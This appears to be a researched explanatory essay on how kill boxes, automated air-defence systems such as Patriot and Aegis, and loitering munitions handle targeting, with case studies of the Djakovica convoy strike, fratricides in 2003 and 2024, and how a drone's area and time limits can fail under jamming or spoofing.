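At around 10.30 on the morning of 14 April, NATO pilots saw villages burning one after another towards the south-east. Near the newest fire, one of them spotted three dark green vehicles of the same shape. He concluded that Serbian forces were setting fire to the houses and were about to burn the next one. An F-16 bombed the leading vehicle at about 11.10, and its pilot passed on the coordinates before leaving to refuel. The pilot of a second F-16 then saw large vehicles near some buildings and dropped a bomb at 11.48.

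Meanwhile, a third aircraft found a much larger convoy on a main road south-east of Djakovica. At 12.16 the convoy was classed as Yugoslav army, and at 12.19 the aircraft attacked it. Two Jaguar jets then dropped one bomb each and missed, and the first F-16 came back and dropped three more. At about 12.40, someone questioned the target because Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 1 pm, an order suspended the attacks until the target could be verified.

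The first judgement, about three green vehicles beside a burning house, seems reasonable. The later attacks targeted different vehicles, in an area that NATO pilots already associated with Serbian forces. The earlier report may have influenced the later crews, though the committee does not say that it did.

NATO said the pilots had looked at the target with the naked eye from 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres). From directly overhead at that height, an eight-metre vehicle looks about as long as one millimetre on a ruler held at arm's length. NATO maintained that the vehicles' size, shape, colour, spacing and speed made them look military, but acknowledged that they looked like tractors in the cockpit video. Yugoslav officials said most of the people in the convoy were women, children and old people returning home in cars, carts and tractors.

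One source told the tribunal that a Harrier pilot had warned an F-16 pilot about the tractors and that a controller had ordered the attack anyway. The committee found nothing to confirm this. It concluded that NATO had not deliberately attacked civilians and that flying above the air defences was lawful, and it recommended against an investigation. But it thought the crews could have benefited from seeing the convoy from lower down early on. Glosson had faced the same choice about altitude over Kuwait, where the main drawback of staying high was that crews wasted bombs on empty revetments.

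The committee partly attributed the mistake to most of the aircraft being F-16s, in which one person both flew and identified the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because Haun was also alone in his cockpit when he recognised the refugees. However, A-10 pilots had specialist training and carried stabilised 20× binoculars.

After the attack, NATO became more cautious about attacking anything moving on the roads. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch, which the committee quotes, took this guidance as a sign that NATO's earlier precautions had been insufficient, though it could not establish when Short issued it. The guidance changed what crews could attack inside the zone but not the zone's boundaries.

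As in 1991, commanders argued afterwards about how many vehicles they had hit. US military leaders first claimed about half of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo. NATO's revised figure was 93 hit, of which 26 were total losses, while the Serbian commander admitted to 13. Haun thinks the tank count was a poor measure because an army that fears air attack will hide its tanks. He prefers to judge the strikes by whether they stopped the Serbian forces from doing what they had come to do. By that measure, the attacks on these forces failed, because they continued the expulsions using rifles and stolen cars.

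### Iraq, 2003

Kill boxes were still cells of 30 by 30 minutes of latitude and longitude in the early fighting in Afghanistan. Before the invasion of Iraq, the air command for the Middle East wrote new procedures, which Neuenswander and colleagues describe. The command labelled every cell in the theatre a kill box and, for the first time, divided each one into nine "keypads" of about 10 by 10 nautical miles. Keypads let commanders specify an area much smaller than a whole box, which mattered when their own troops were advancing through the grid.

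Permission now depended on whether a box was open. While it was, land forces kept artillery and rocket fire below an agreed altitude, and aircraft could carry out interdiction above that altitude. A box that was not open was just a square on the map, available for any kind of activity. The distinction is similar today, except that a kill box does not exist until a commander establishes one.

Calling every square a kill box caused confusion. Controllers used the boxes to direct all kinds of traffic, so a crew told to proceed to kill box 18I might be going there to refuel. According to Fillman and DeFore, assigning an aircraft to a box did not mean that anyone had coordinated with nearby forces, and the boxes did not appear in the airspace control order. A pilot therefore could not take the words "kill box" as permission to attack and had to know the box's current status.

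The placement of the fire support coordination line caused a separate argument. The US Army's 3rd Infantry Division complained in its after-action report, reproduced by StrategyPage (2024), that the line lay about 140 kilometres ahead of its troops. Doctrine at the time put it at 30 to 40 kilometres, roughly as far as the division's artillery and rockets could reach. The division called the ground beyond their range, up to the line, "dead space".

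That strip was about 100 kilometres deep. A column of trucks moving at 50 kilometres an hour would take two hours to cross it, out of range of the division's guns and in an area where aircraft could attack less freely than farther out. A kill box on the near side of the line could lift that restriction, but a land commander whose troops are advancing quickly has good reason to hesitate before opening one.

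The US Marine Corps, which advanced on Baghdad alongside the Army, was used to controlling more of its own air support. In 1991, according to Frostic, Marine jump jets would fly first to a close air support area, then continue deeper to look for interdiction targets if nobody there needed them. Before the 2003 invasion, the Marines believed their own air support centre could manage air defence, airspace and strikes for the 1st Marine Division. Air & Space Forces Magazine objects that strictly applying this approach would not have served the wider force. The Army division wanted the air command to be able to attack closer to its troops, while the Marines wanted more control over the aircraft supporting them. Dividing the map into smaller squares could not settle either dispute, because both were about who should control the air attacks ahead of the troops.

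The invasion also saw Patriot missile batteries shoot down friendly aircraft, but those cases concern air defence and a different set of rules.

### The first manual

By 2003, kill boxes had been used in several wars but still had no official manual. The first one, *Kill Box*, noted that the Pentagon's dictionary defined a kill box as a three-dimensional "area reference", roughly a map grid with height, but that no formal doctrine explained how to use it.

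According to Neuenswander and colleagues, after the Iraq invasion officers wanted the kill box to become a fire support coordination measure. They wanted aircraft to go to a kill box only to attack something, and to navigate by a separate grid instead. They also wanted two types of kill box and cells smaller than ten miles across.

The manual of June 2005 adopted most of this. It introduced the blue and purple boxes and moved refuelling and other routine traffic to a separate grid. Under the new rules, a controller would send an aircraft to refuel in "cell 18I", and "kill box" would mean an area where a commander had agreed to attacks. The smaller cells came later, with the worldwide grid that planners use now.

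The name and the colours nearly disappeared soon afterwards. While the manual was still being prepared, the Pentagon began testing ways to improve kill boxes, and the test eventually produced a replacement called the joint fires area. Its draft procedures kept about 85% of the information in the 2005 manual, but the new measure had no blue or purple versions. It marked only the area to be attacked and the airspace needed to keep aircraft and shells apart.

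The officers revising the manual in 2008 considered replacing the term "kill box" with "joint fires area". Some of their colleagues had already argued that "kill box" was too barbaric. The officers borrowed the joint fires area's best practices but kept the old name and colours, largely because the new system needed a computer program that was not due until 2009. They did not want to base procedures on a tool that nobody had tried in the field. US Forces Korea had already adapted the joint fires area for its own use and told the group that it would not go back to the term "kill box".

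## What happens in air defence zones, where a machine may select the target?

A pilot or controller picks each target in a kill box. In air defence, however, a commander can authorise fire across a block of sky in advance and let a computer pick the targets, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to do it. Armed forces have worked this way for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the failures in detail.

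### Who may fire, and how sure they must be

Fighter and missile engagement zones keep the two apart, so friendly aircraft stay out of a missile zone or follow set routes through it. A joint engagement zone lets both engage targets in the same airspace at the same time. This leaves the enemy fewer gaps, but missile crews must then tell friendly fighters from hostile ones during a fight, so it works only with very good identification.

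Identification often starts with a coded radio signal from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. An aircraft that approaches a missile zone and doesn't reply could be an enemy bomber, an airliner or a friendly jet with an electrical fault. If the weapons control status is "free", the crew may fire on the basis of the missing reply alone. Under "tight", the crew needs evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Under "hold", it may fire only on an order or in self-defence.

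"Tight" is therefore close to the rule in a kill box, where crews need positive identification, while "free" is looser than anything a kill box permits. Commanders can also set different statuses for different kinds of target, so they might let crews fire freely at ballistic missiles but hold fire against aircraft. This is sensible as long as the system can distinguish between the two.

### A Patriot engagement, step by step

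Patriot is the US Army's long-range air defence missile system. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control cabin with two operators. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. It draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the Army.

When the radar detects an object, the computer begins a "track", a running record of the object's movement. The computer sorts the track into a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or cruise missile, based on the object's speed and path, where it came from and whether it is following the published airspace rules. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

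| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The crew loads the IFF codes and readies the launchers | The same, but a ready launcher can now fire without another command |
| Classification | The computer assigns a category | The same |
| Checking | The operators add what they know from outside and apply the rules of engagement | The same, if they have time |
| Firing | The system fires only if an operator authorises it | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
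| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | The same |

An operator who hesitates in semi-automatic mode misses the chance to fire, whereas in automatic mode the missile launches unless the operator vetoes it. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence, the international relations scholars Bode and Watts put the time for a veto at only a few seconds. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives an operator few points at which to steer the process without stopping it.

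Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is much more crowded. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. The guidance changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which were too fast for people to handle each step of the engagement.

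The Army was very confident in automatic mode after that war. Officially, Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the true share below 9%. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence and urged the Army to be cautious. The Army did not take his advice, and went on to cut its crews' training and use less experienced operators.

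### Limits set in advance on ships

Aegis is the radar and weapons control system on many American cruisers and destroyers. Crews can enter rules in advance about an object's range, speed, height and response to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. A hypothetical rule could cover anything within 20 nautical miles that is flying towards the ship below 500 feet, at more than 500 knots, and not answering IFF. Depending on the mode, the computer then alerts the crew, recommends a shot or fires by itself unless someone stops it.

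Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its computer also works from limits such as an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the gun can reportedly track six targets at once. In automatic mode, it can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a person could hardly approve each burst.

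The range limit works like the boundary of a zone, except that it moves with the ship. The speed and height limits serve as a target profile. A friendly jet coming in to land on an aircraft carrier could meet several of these conditions, and if its transponder has failed, it may meet them all.

A crew that makes the decision itself can still shoot down the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to make that judgement. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. (Bode and Watts write that Aegis showed a descent, which is evidently a mistake.) The Pentagon's investigators thought combat stress had probably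 played a significant part.

### The British Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. But they shot down two friendly aircraft because the system classified both as missiles.

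*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the board of inquiry's account of a Patriot strike on a British jet. On the night of 22 March 2003 (Bode and Watts give the date as 24 March), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The second jet's pilot and navigator died instantly.

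The board listed eight groups of contributory factors, beginning with the classification criteria. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have reflected only the threat from Iraq. The criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land.

The jet and the battery both had IFF problems. The board concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, and a reply to one would have prevented the engagement. But it did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a factor too, though having them would presumably have made no difference if the transponder had no power at all.

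The battery was also working almost alone, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown a friendly jet on its way home. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of the Patriots' positions.

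Patriot training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but it is hard for people to wait when they believe a missile is coming at them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that they had complied, and blamed the rules for not being robust enough.

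### The US Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and detected a Navy F/A-18. The strike killed the pilot, Nathan White, bringing the deaths from the two shootdowns to three.

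Commanders had added a human check, but it failed because the person responsible for it either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would cause. According to a December 2004 Washington Post report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, the military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

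### Two errors among 41,000 flights

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its eleven engagements were against friendly forces. The Army called this rate unacceptable.

Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Two mistaken shots in that many flights is one in 20,500, so a system could classify 99.995% of friendly flights correctly and still make both mistakes. The calculation is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. But it shows how a system can look very reliable in testing and still produce an alarming share of wrong shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

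The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews did not face one. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had declined.

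The board recommended repairing IFF, giving air defence crews a better shared picture, and changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft, which would have reduced the reliance on target classification. Friendly troops normally stay out of a kill box, but pilots returning in 2003 had to fly through airspace that Patriot crews were watching for missiles.

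After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017. By then instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but training was not much longer and similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

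### Has the operator become a formality?

Bode and Watts argue that the 2003 shootdowns were part of a much longer decline in human control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them. They say designers have added those features gradually, and operators have gone from controlling the weapon to watching it. The operator now has little to do for hours and then must spot an error within seconds, in a process that few people fully understand.

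Bode and Watts call this control "meaningless" because operators cannot properly deliberate and because the human part of each decision has shrunk over time. They conclude that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it and have a real opportunity to question its output. More broadly, they argue that governments have come to treat a token human role as acceptable by using such systems for decades without much discussion, even while diplomats debate how much control the law should require.

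Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, the military's similar requirement for positive human control could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

The Patriot cases are strong evidence for the first part of the argument. The other three cases are weaker evidence, because automation may have played a smaller part in them. The Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from the ship's computer. An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the missile system was probably in manual mode, though its operator had only about ten seconds to decide. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, but it is uncertain how much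 control people had over it.

Choosing cases in which something went wrong also leaves out the engagements that worked. Watts conceded in 2023 that open sources generally cannot establish how much an operator does in practice, which makes a decline across 28 systems hard to measure. The claim about norms is also difficult to sustain, because the Air Force did not accept Patriot's way of operating once it had killed a Navy pilot. It is more troubling that the Air Force accepted it for as long as nothing went wrong.

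Defenders of these systems reply that the systems protect people and ships under supervision, mostly against missiles and aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour rules on human control, accept that milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems and for other weapons in very limited surroundings. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as an example of a task where having a human in the loop can make performance worse. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

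This argument is a good defence of Phalanx firing at a missile over open sea, but it fits the 2003 shootdowns much less well. The crew that shot down the Tornado was acting in self-defence, and hurried because it believed a missile was coming at it. Supervisors were present at both shootdowns, and one supervisor set off the second by accident. The restriction to missiles did not protect either aircraft, because the computer's classification determined what counted as a missile.

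The danger Patriot posed depended on who else was in the sky. Its automatic mode stopped Iraqi missiles, but it also threatened pilots whose route home crossed its field of fire, and describing the zone as defensive does not keep those pilots out of it.

### More friendly aircraft shot down, 2024 to 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy found the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile. The jet's pilot and weapons officer ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

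Much of what went wrong in the Patriot case went wrong again. The ship's IFF was faulty, and the people on watch didn't know. Its data link, which should have shown where friendly aircraft were, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the two jets "unknown". Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed without the battle watch captain on the strike group's staff giving an order to cease fire.

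The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Navy investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. A person therefore made this decision, rather than an automatic mode, and he had a false picture of the airspace. The IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

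Fighters seem to have shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents in 2026. On 2 March, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived. Later reports, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground. Phillips's *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026) reported that an American F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Its pilot ejected. If the early accounts are right, neither case is much evidence about automatic selection, but both show that pilots can also mistake friendly aircraft for enemies.

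## How does an autonomous weapon keep to an area and a time limit?

Patriot batteries and Aegis ships stay with their operators, but a missile or drone that flies off to search for targets has to carry its limits with it. Some limits are stored in its computer, such as the coordinates of a box's corners, and others are physical, such as the amount of fuel in its tank. Physical limits are less precise, but an enemy can't change them with a radio jammer.

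Suppose the staff in the river-crossing example has no jets to spare and sends an armed drone to hunt for howitzers by itself. The drone gets the same quadrant, the same hours from one to five, and the same no-fire circle with a two-kilometre radius around the village, but nobody will look at the trucks before it attacks.

### Loading the limits

Before launch, the operator enters the corners of the quadrant, the centre and radius of the circle, the start and end times, and a target profile that fits towed howitzers. The operator also chooses what the drone will do when its time runs out or if it can no longer determine its position.

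The drone gets its position mainly from satellite navigation. Its receiver compares the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites, which usually locates the drone to within several metres. If the signals fail, the drone uses inertial navigation, in which sensors measure its acceleration and turns, and a computer uses these to calculate how far and in what direction it has moved from its last known position. Some drones also compare camera pictures of the ground with stored images.

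The software then checks the boundary with simple geometry, testing many times a second whether the drone's latitude and longitude lie within the quadrant's limits and whether the crossroads is more than two kilometres away. Keeping time is even easier, because a cheap quartz clock that gains 20 millionths of a second every second will be only about 0.3 seconds fast at the end of a four-hour box.

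The drone normally keeps its seeker, the sensor that finds targets, off until it reaches a set point, such as the edge of the box, because anything in the seeker's view could become a target. But a seeker with a range of three kilometres can still detect objects up to two kilometres outside the box when the drone is one kilometre inside the edge. The software therefore has to calculate the position of each possible target as well as the drone's own, and reject any target outside the box.

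The target profile for a howitzer might combine a length, an outline and a pattern of heat. Programmers can set a loose match, which will detect more howitzers but also mistake more farm machinery for them, or a strict one, which will miss guns under camouflage nets. The profile does not include the people with bundles in the back of the lorry, who made the crew hold fire in the earlier example. The drone will ignore their lorry if the profile covers only howitzers, but may attack it if the staff widens the profile to military trucks.

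At the edge of the box, the drone turns round and starts another pass. When its time runs out at five o'clock, it may fly home, which takes fuel it could have spent searching. It may land and disarm itself, though its warhead may still be live on the ground, or blow itself up in the air, which drops debris on whatever is below. It may also ask an operator for instructions, which requires a working radio link.

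### From a shell to a drone that stays up for hours

SADARM ("sense and destroy armor"), an American artillery shell, has the smallest search area among well-known weapons. The shell releases two submunitions over the target. Each spins as it falls by parachute, scanning the ground with radar and an infrared sensor. When the readings match an armoured vehicle or a gun, the submunition fires a slug of metal down through the roof. If it finds nothing, it is supposed to destroy itself. US Army gunners used SADARM in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles.

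Each submunition searches a circle about 150 metres across, or less than two hectares, for a few seconds. The quadrant in the river-crossing example is about 31,000 times as large. The submunition stays within its area mainly because it is falling and cannot fly elsewhere. The main risk is that the gunners aim at the wrong place, as with any shell.

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at vehicles, can search farther away. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes two ways of firing the original version. In direct mode, the pilot marks the target before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, the target is out of sight, and the crew programs the missile to search a particular area and attack vehicles there. Its radar works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about three millimetres, and produces an image detailed enough for software to compare with the shapes of vehicles.

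CSIS calls the search area a "kill box", but here the term means a setting in the missile's software, not a way of coordinating with other forces. A crew could program a small search area inside a much larger official kill box, or in a place where no commander had opened one.

The original Brimstone has a range of 8 to 20 kilometres and passes the speed of sound three seconds after its motor ignites. At that speed, 20 kilometres takes about a minute, so the missile has a fairly tight time limit whatever the crew enters. A car could still drive into the box after launch, within that time.

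The US Air Force planned a small jet-powered weapon called the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), with a laser scanner that built up three-dimensional shapes of vehicles. It would have flown for about half an hour and searched an area on the order of 100 square kilometres. The Air Force cancelled it in the 2000s, before it entered service.

At sea, the US Navy had already fielded a weapon that could search a larger area. From the 1980s, ships and submarines carried an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile with a range of roughly 250 nautical miles, a distance it took about half an hour to fly. In that time, a ship steaming at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in a direction unknown to the crew that fired the missile. When the missile arrived, the ship could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles, or 2,400 square kilometres. The missile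 flew a search pattern and used radar to find the ship, but it might find a neutral merchant ship first. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

Loitering munitions are expendable drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. The Israeli-made Harpy attacks air defence radars. It can fly for about two and a half hours by the usual published figures, and its maker advertises up to nine for a later version. Its target profile is unusually narrow, because few civilians own anything that transmits like a missile battery's radar. But the drone can't determine from a radar transmission who is standing next to the antenna, or whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital.

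| Weapon | Search area | Time | Target profile | Use in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADARM submunition | Circle about 150 metres across | Seconds | Armoured vehicles and guns | Iraq, 2003 |
| Brimstone in indirect mode | An area that the crew sets within the missile's range of up to 20 kilometres | About a minute of flight | Vehicles | Many launches of the missile, but little evidence about this mode |
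| LOCAAS | Roughly 100 square kilometres | About half an hour | Vehicles | None |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | About 2,400 square kilometres in the case above | About half an hour to arrive, then the search | Ships | None |
| Harpy | An area that the operator sets, possibly hundreds of kilometres away | About two and a half hours, or longer for a later version | Radar transmissions | Uncertain in autonomous mode |

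As the area grows, the operator knows less about what is in it. A gunner firing SADARM normally has a recent report of enemy vehicles in the target area, while a Harpy operator may only suspect that a radar will come on sometime that afternoon. The chance of a mistake also grows with area and time, but not always in proportion.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether anyone has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode, though many people describe it as an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers advertise most of the others as needing an operator to authorise each strike and letting that operator call it off. Bode and Watts could not tell from public sources how much control operators really have, a difficulty they also had with air defence systems.

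### The search mode that the rules of engagement ruled out

The Brimstone missile shows how a military can own a weapon that searches a box by itself and not use it that way. The Royal Air Force asked for an autonomous, all-weather missile in 1982, when it expected to fight columns of Soviet tanks in Germany. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) explains that a crew could fire towards the enemy and rely on the missile to find tanks, because the surroundings were certain to be hostile. Crews could largely identify a tank as hostile by which side of the front line it was on.

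By the time Brimstone entered service in 2005, British aircraft were flying over countries where fighters lived among civilians. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser seeker so that a crew could guide the missile onto a particular vehicle, and the new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service in 2008.

According to Unmanned Systems Technology, British rules of engagement over Syria and Iraq required crews to identify the target visually and lock the missile onto it before launch. This ruled out the missile's autonomous search, so a person controlled the attack from the choice of target to impact. British aircraft fired 21 Brimstones in the two countries in November and December 2015, according to CSIS, and if crews followed the rules, none of these missiles was used to search an area for targets autonomously.

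It is less clear whether people or the missiles chose the targets in Libya in 2011. CSIS reports that more than 98% of Brimstones hit their targets there. That figure doesn't show who chose the targets, so it isn't evidence that autonomous targeting works, though people sometimes treat it as such. On 15 September, Tornados fired a salvo at vehicles near Sebha and destroyed seven or eight. A salvo would make sense with the radar seeker, because a laser can mark only one vehicle at a time, but CSIS does not say which mode the crews used. Even if the missiles homed by radar, the crews may have seen the vehicles before firing.

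Britain later sent Brimstones to Ukraine. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air power researcher at the British defence institute, calls the missile the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war so far. He says it can find and destroy vehicles in a "target grid" that its operators assign, and that several missiles can communicate to avoid attacking the same vehicle. CSIS mentions no such link between missiles. Bronk describes what Brimstone can do but gives no case in which Ukrainian crews sent it to search a grid for targets they hadn't already found.

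### The drones of 2025 and 2026

Many drones that companies advertise as autonomous only follow a target that a person has picked. A pilot marks a truck on the video feed, and software then tracks the truck's image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the pilot's connection. Auterion, a drone software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits of this kind to Ukraine by the end of the year. Such a drone can still switch to a similar truck nearby by mistake, but it doesn't search an area for targets, so the boundary matters little.

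Most attacks in Ukraine still involve several people. In a mid-2026 study, CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. It also estimates that it takes three to six people to hit one target with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. One of them is a commander who decides on the attack. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine, but neither necessarily takes the decision away from the commander.

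Russia's V2U drone is the best-known candidate for a weapon that searches for targets on its own. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that the drone could find and choose targets by itself and appeared to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. CSIS contradicts itself about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous system. It first says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

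The two statements could both be true if the V2U selects targets alone but still needs people to plan its flight. It would then meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only selecting and engaging targets. Neither account establishes what boundaries or time limits Russian crews load into the drone. CSIS says that no Western-style ethical or regulatory limits have slowed its development.

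Evidence from elsewhere is no firmer. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in 2020, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked a target alone or killed anyone, although newspapers took the report as evidence of the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack, but it had reason to play down a capability that other companies advertise.

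The United States is buying far more drones than it has used. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and asked for about $54 billion for the group for the 2027 fiscal year, or 240 times as much. The request suggests how many drones might one day need area and time limits, though it doesn't show that any of them will search for targets alone.

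CSIS argues for looking at the software that directs drones rather than at the drones themselves. Armies increasingly use software that combines reports from many sensors and assigns each target to the closest drone. If this software picked targets without a person, it could direct attacks along the whole front even if each drone stayed in a box a few kilometres wide. Limiting each drone would then do little to limit the system, so someone would also have to set an area and end time for the software.

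### How a boundary fails

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise. A receiver can detect this, so the designers can decide in advance what the drone should do. In the river-crossing example, it might switch off its seeker and fly home by inertial navigation.

Inertial navigation becomes less accurate over time, and quickly if the sensors are cheap. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the error in position after time *t* is roughly ½*bt*². With a small error of a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.01 metres per second squared, a drone's calculated position is wrong by about 18 metres after one minute. After ten minutes it is wrong by nearly 1.8 kilometres, a hundred times as much. Errors in measuring turns would add to this. A camera that recognised a landmark such as a bridge could correct the calculated position.

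An error of 1.8 kilometres moves the drone's no-fire circle by the same amount. The village crossroads would still be inside the circle, but only 200 metres from its edge. Houses on that side of the village would be outside it, even though the software was working correctly.

A false satellite signal, known as spoofing, is worse than jamming because the drone may get no warning that its calculated position is wrong. If the enemy shifts that position three kilometres to the south, a drone that has crossed the northern edge of the box by two kilometres will calculate that it is one kilometre inside. It will not apply its rule for leaving the area, so it will not turn back. If the drone also sets its clock by the satellites, a false signal might keep it operating past its time limit. Designers can make these attacks harder by checking satellite positions against the inertial sensors and by counting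 the time since launch on a separate clock.

Targets can cross the boundary too. Suppose the drone commits to an attack 20 seconds before impact, when the howitzers are 150 metres from the no-fire circle and heading towards it at 30 kilometres an hour. They will travel about 167 metres in that time, so the drone will hit them inside the circle. It can avoid this only by predicting where they will be or by breaking off the attack, and breaking off may not be possible in the last few seconds.

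Like the jet's crew, the operator has to leave a margin for fragments outside the circle. For the drone, the margin must also cover the target's movement and the error in position:

margin = (target's speed × time to impact) + reach of the fragments + error in position

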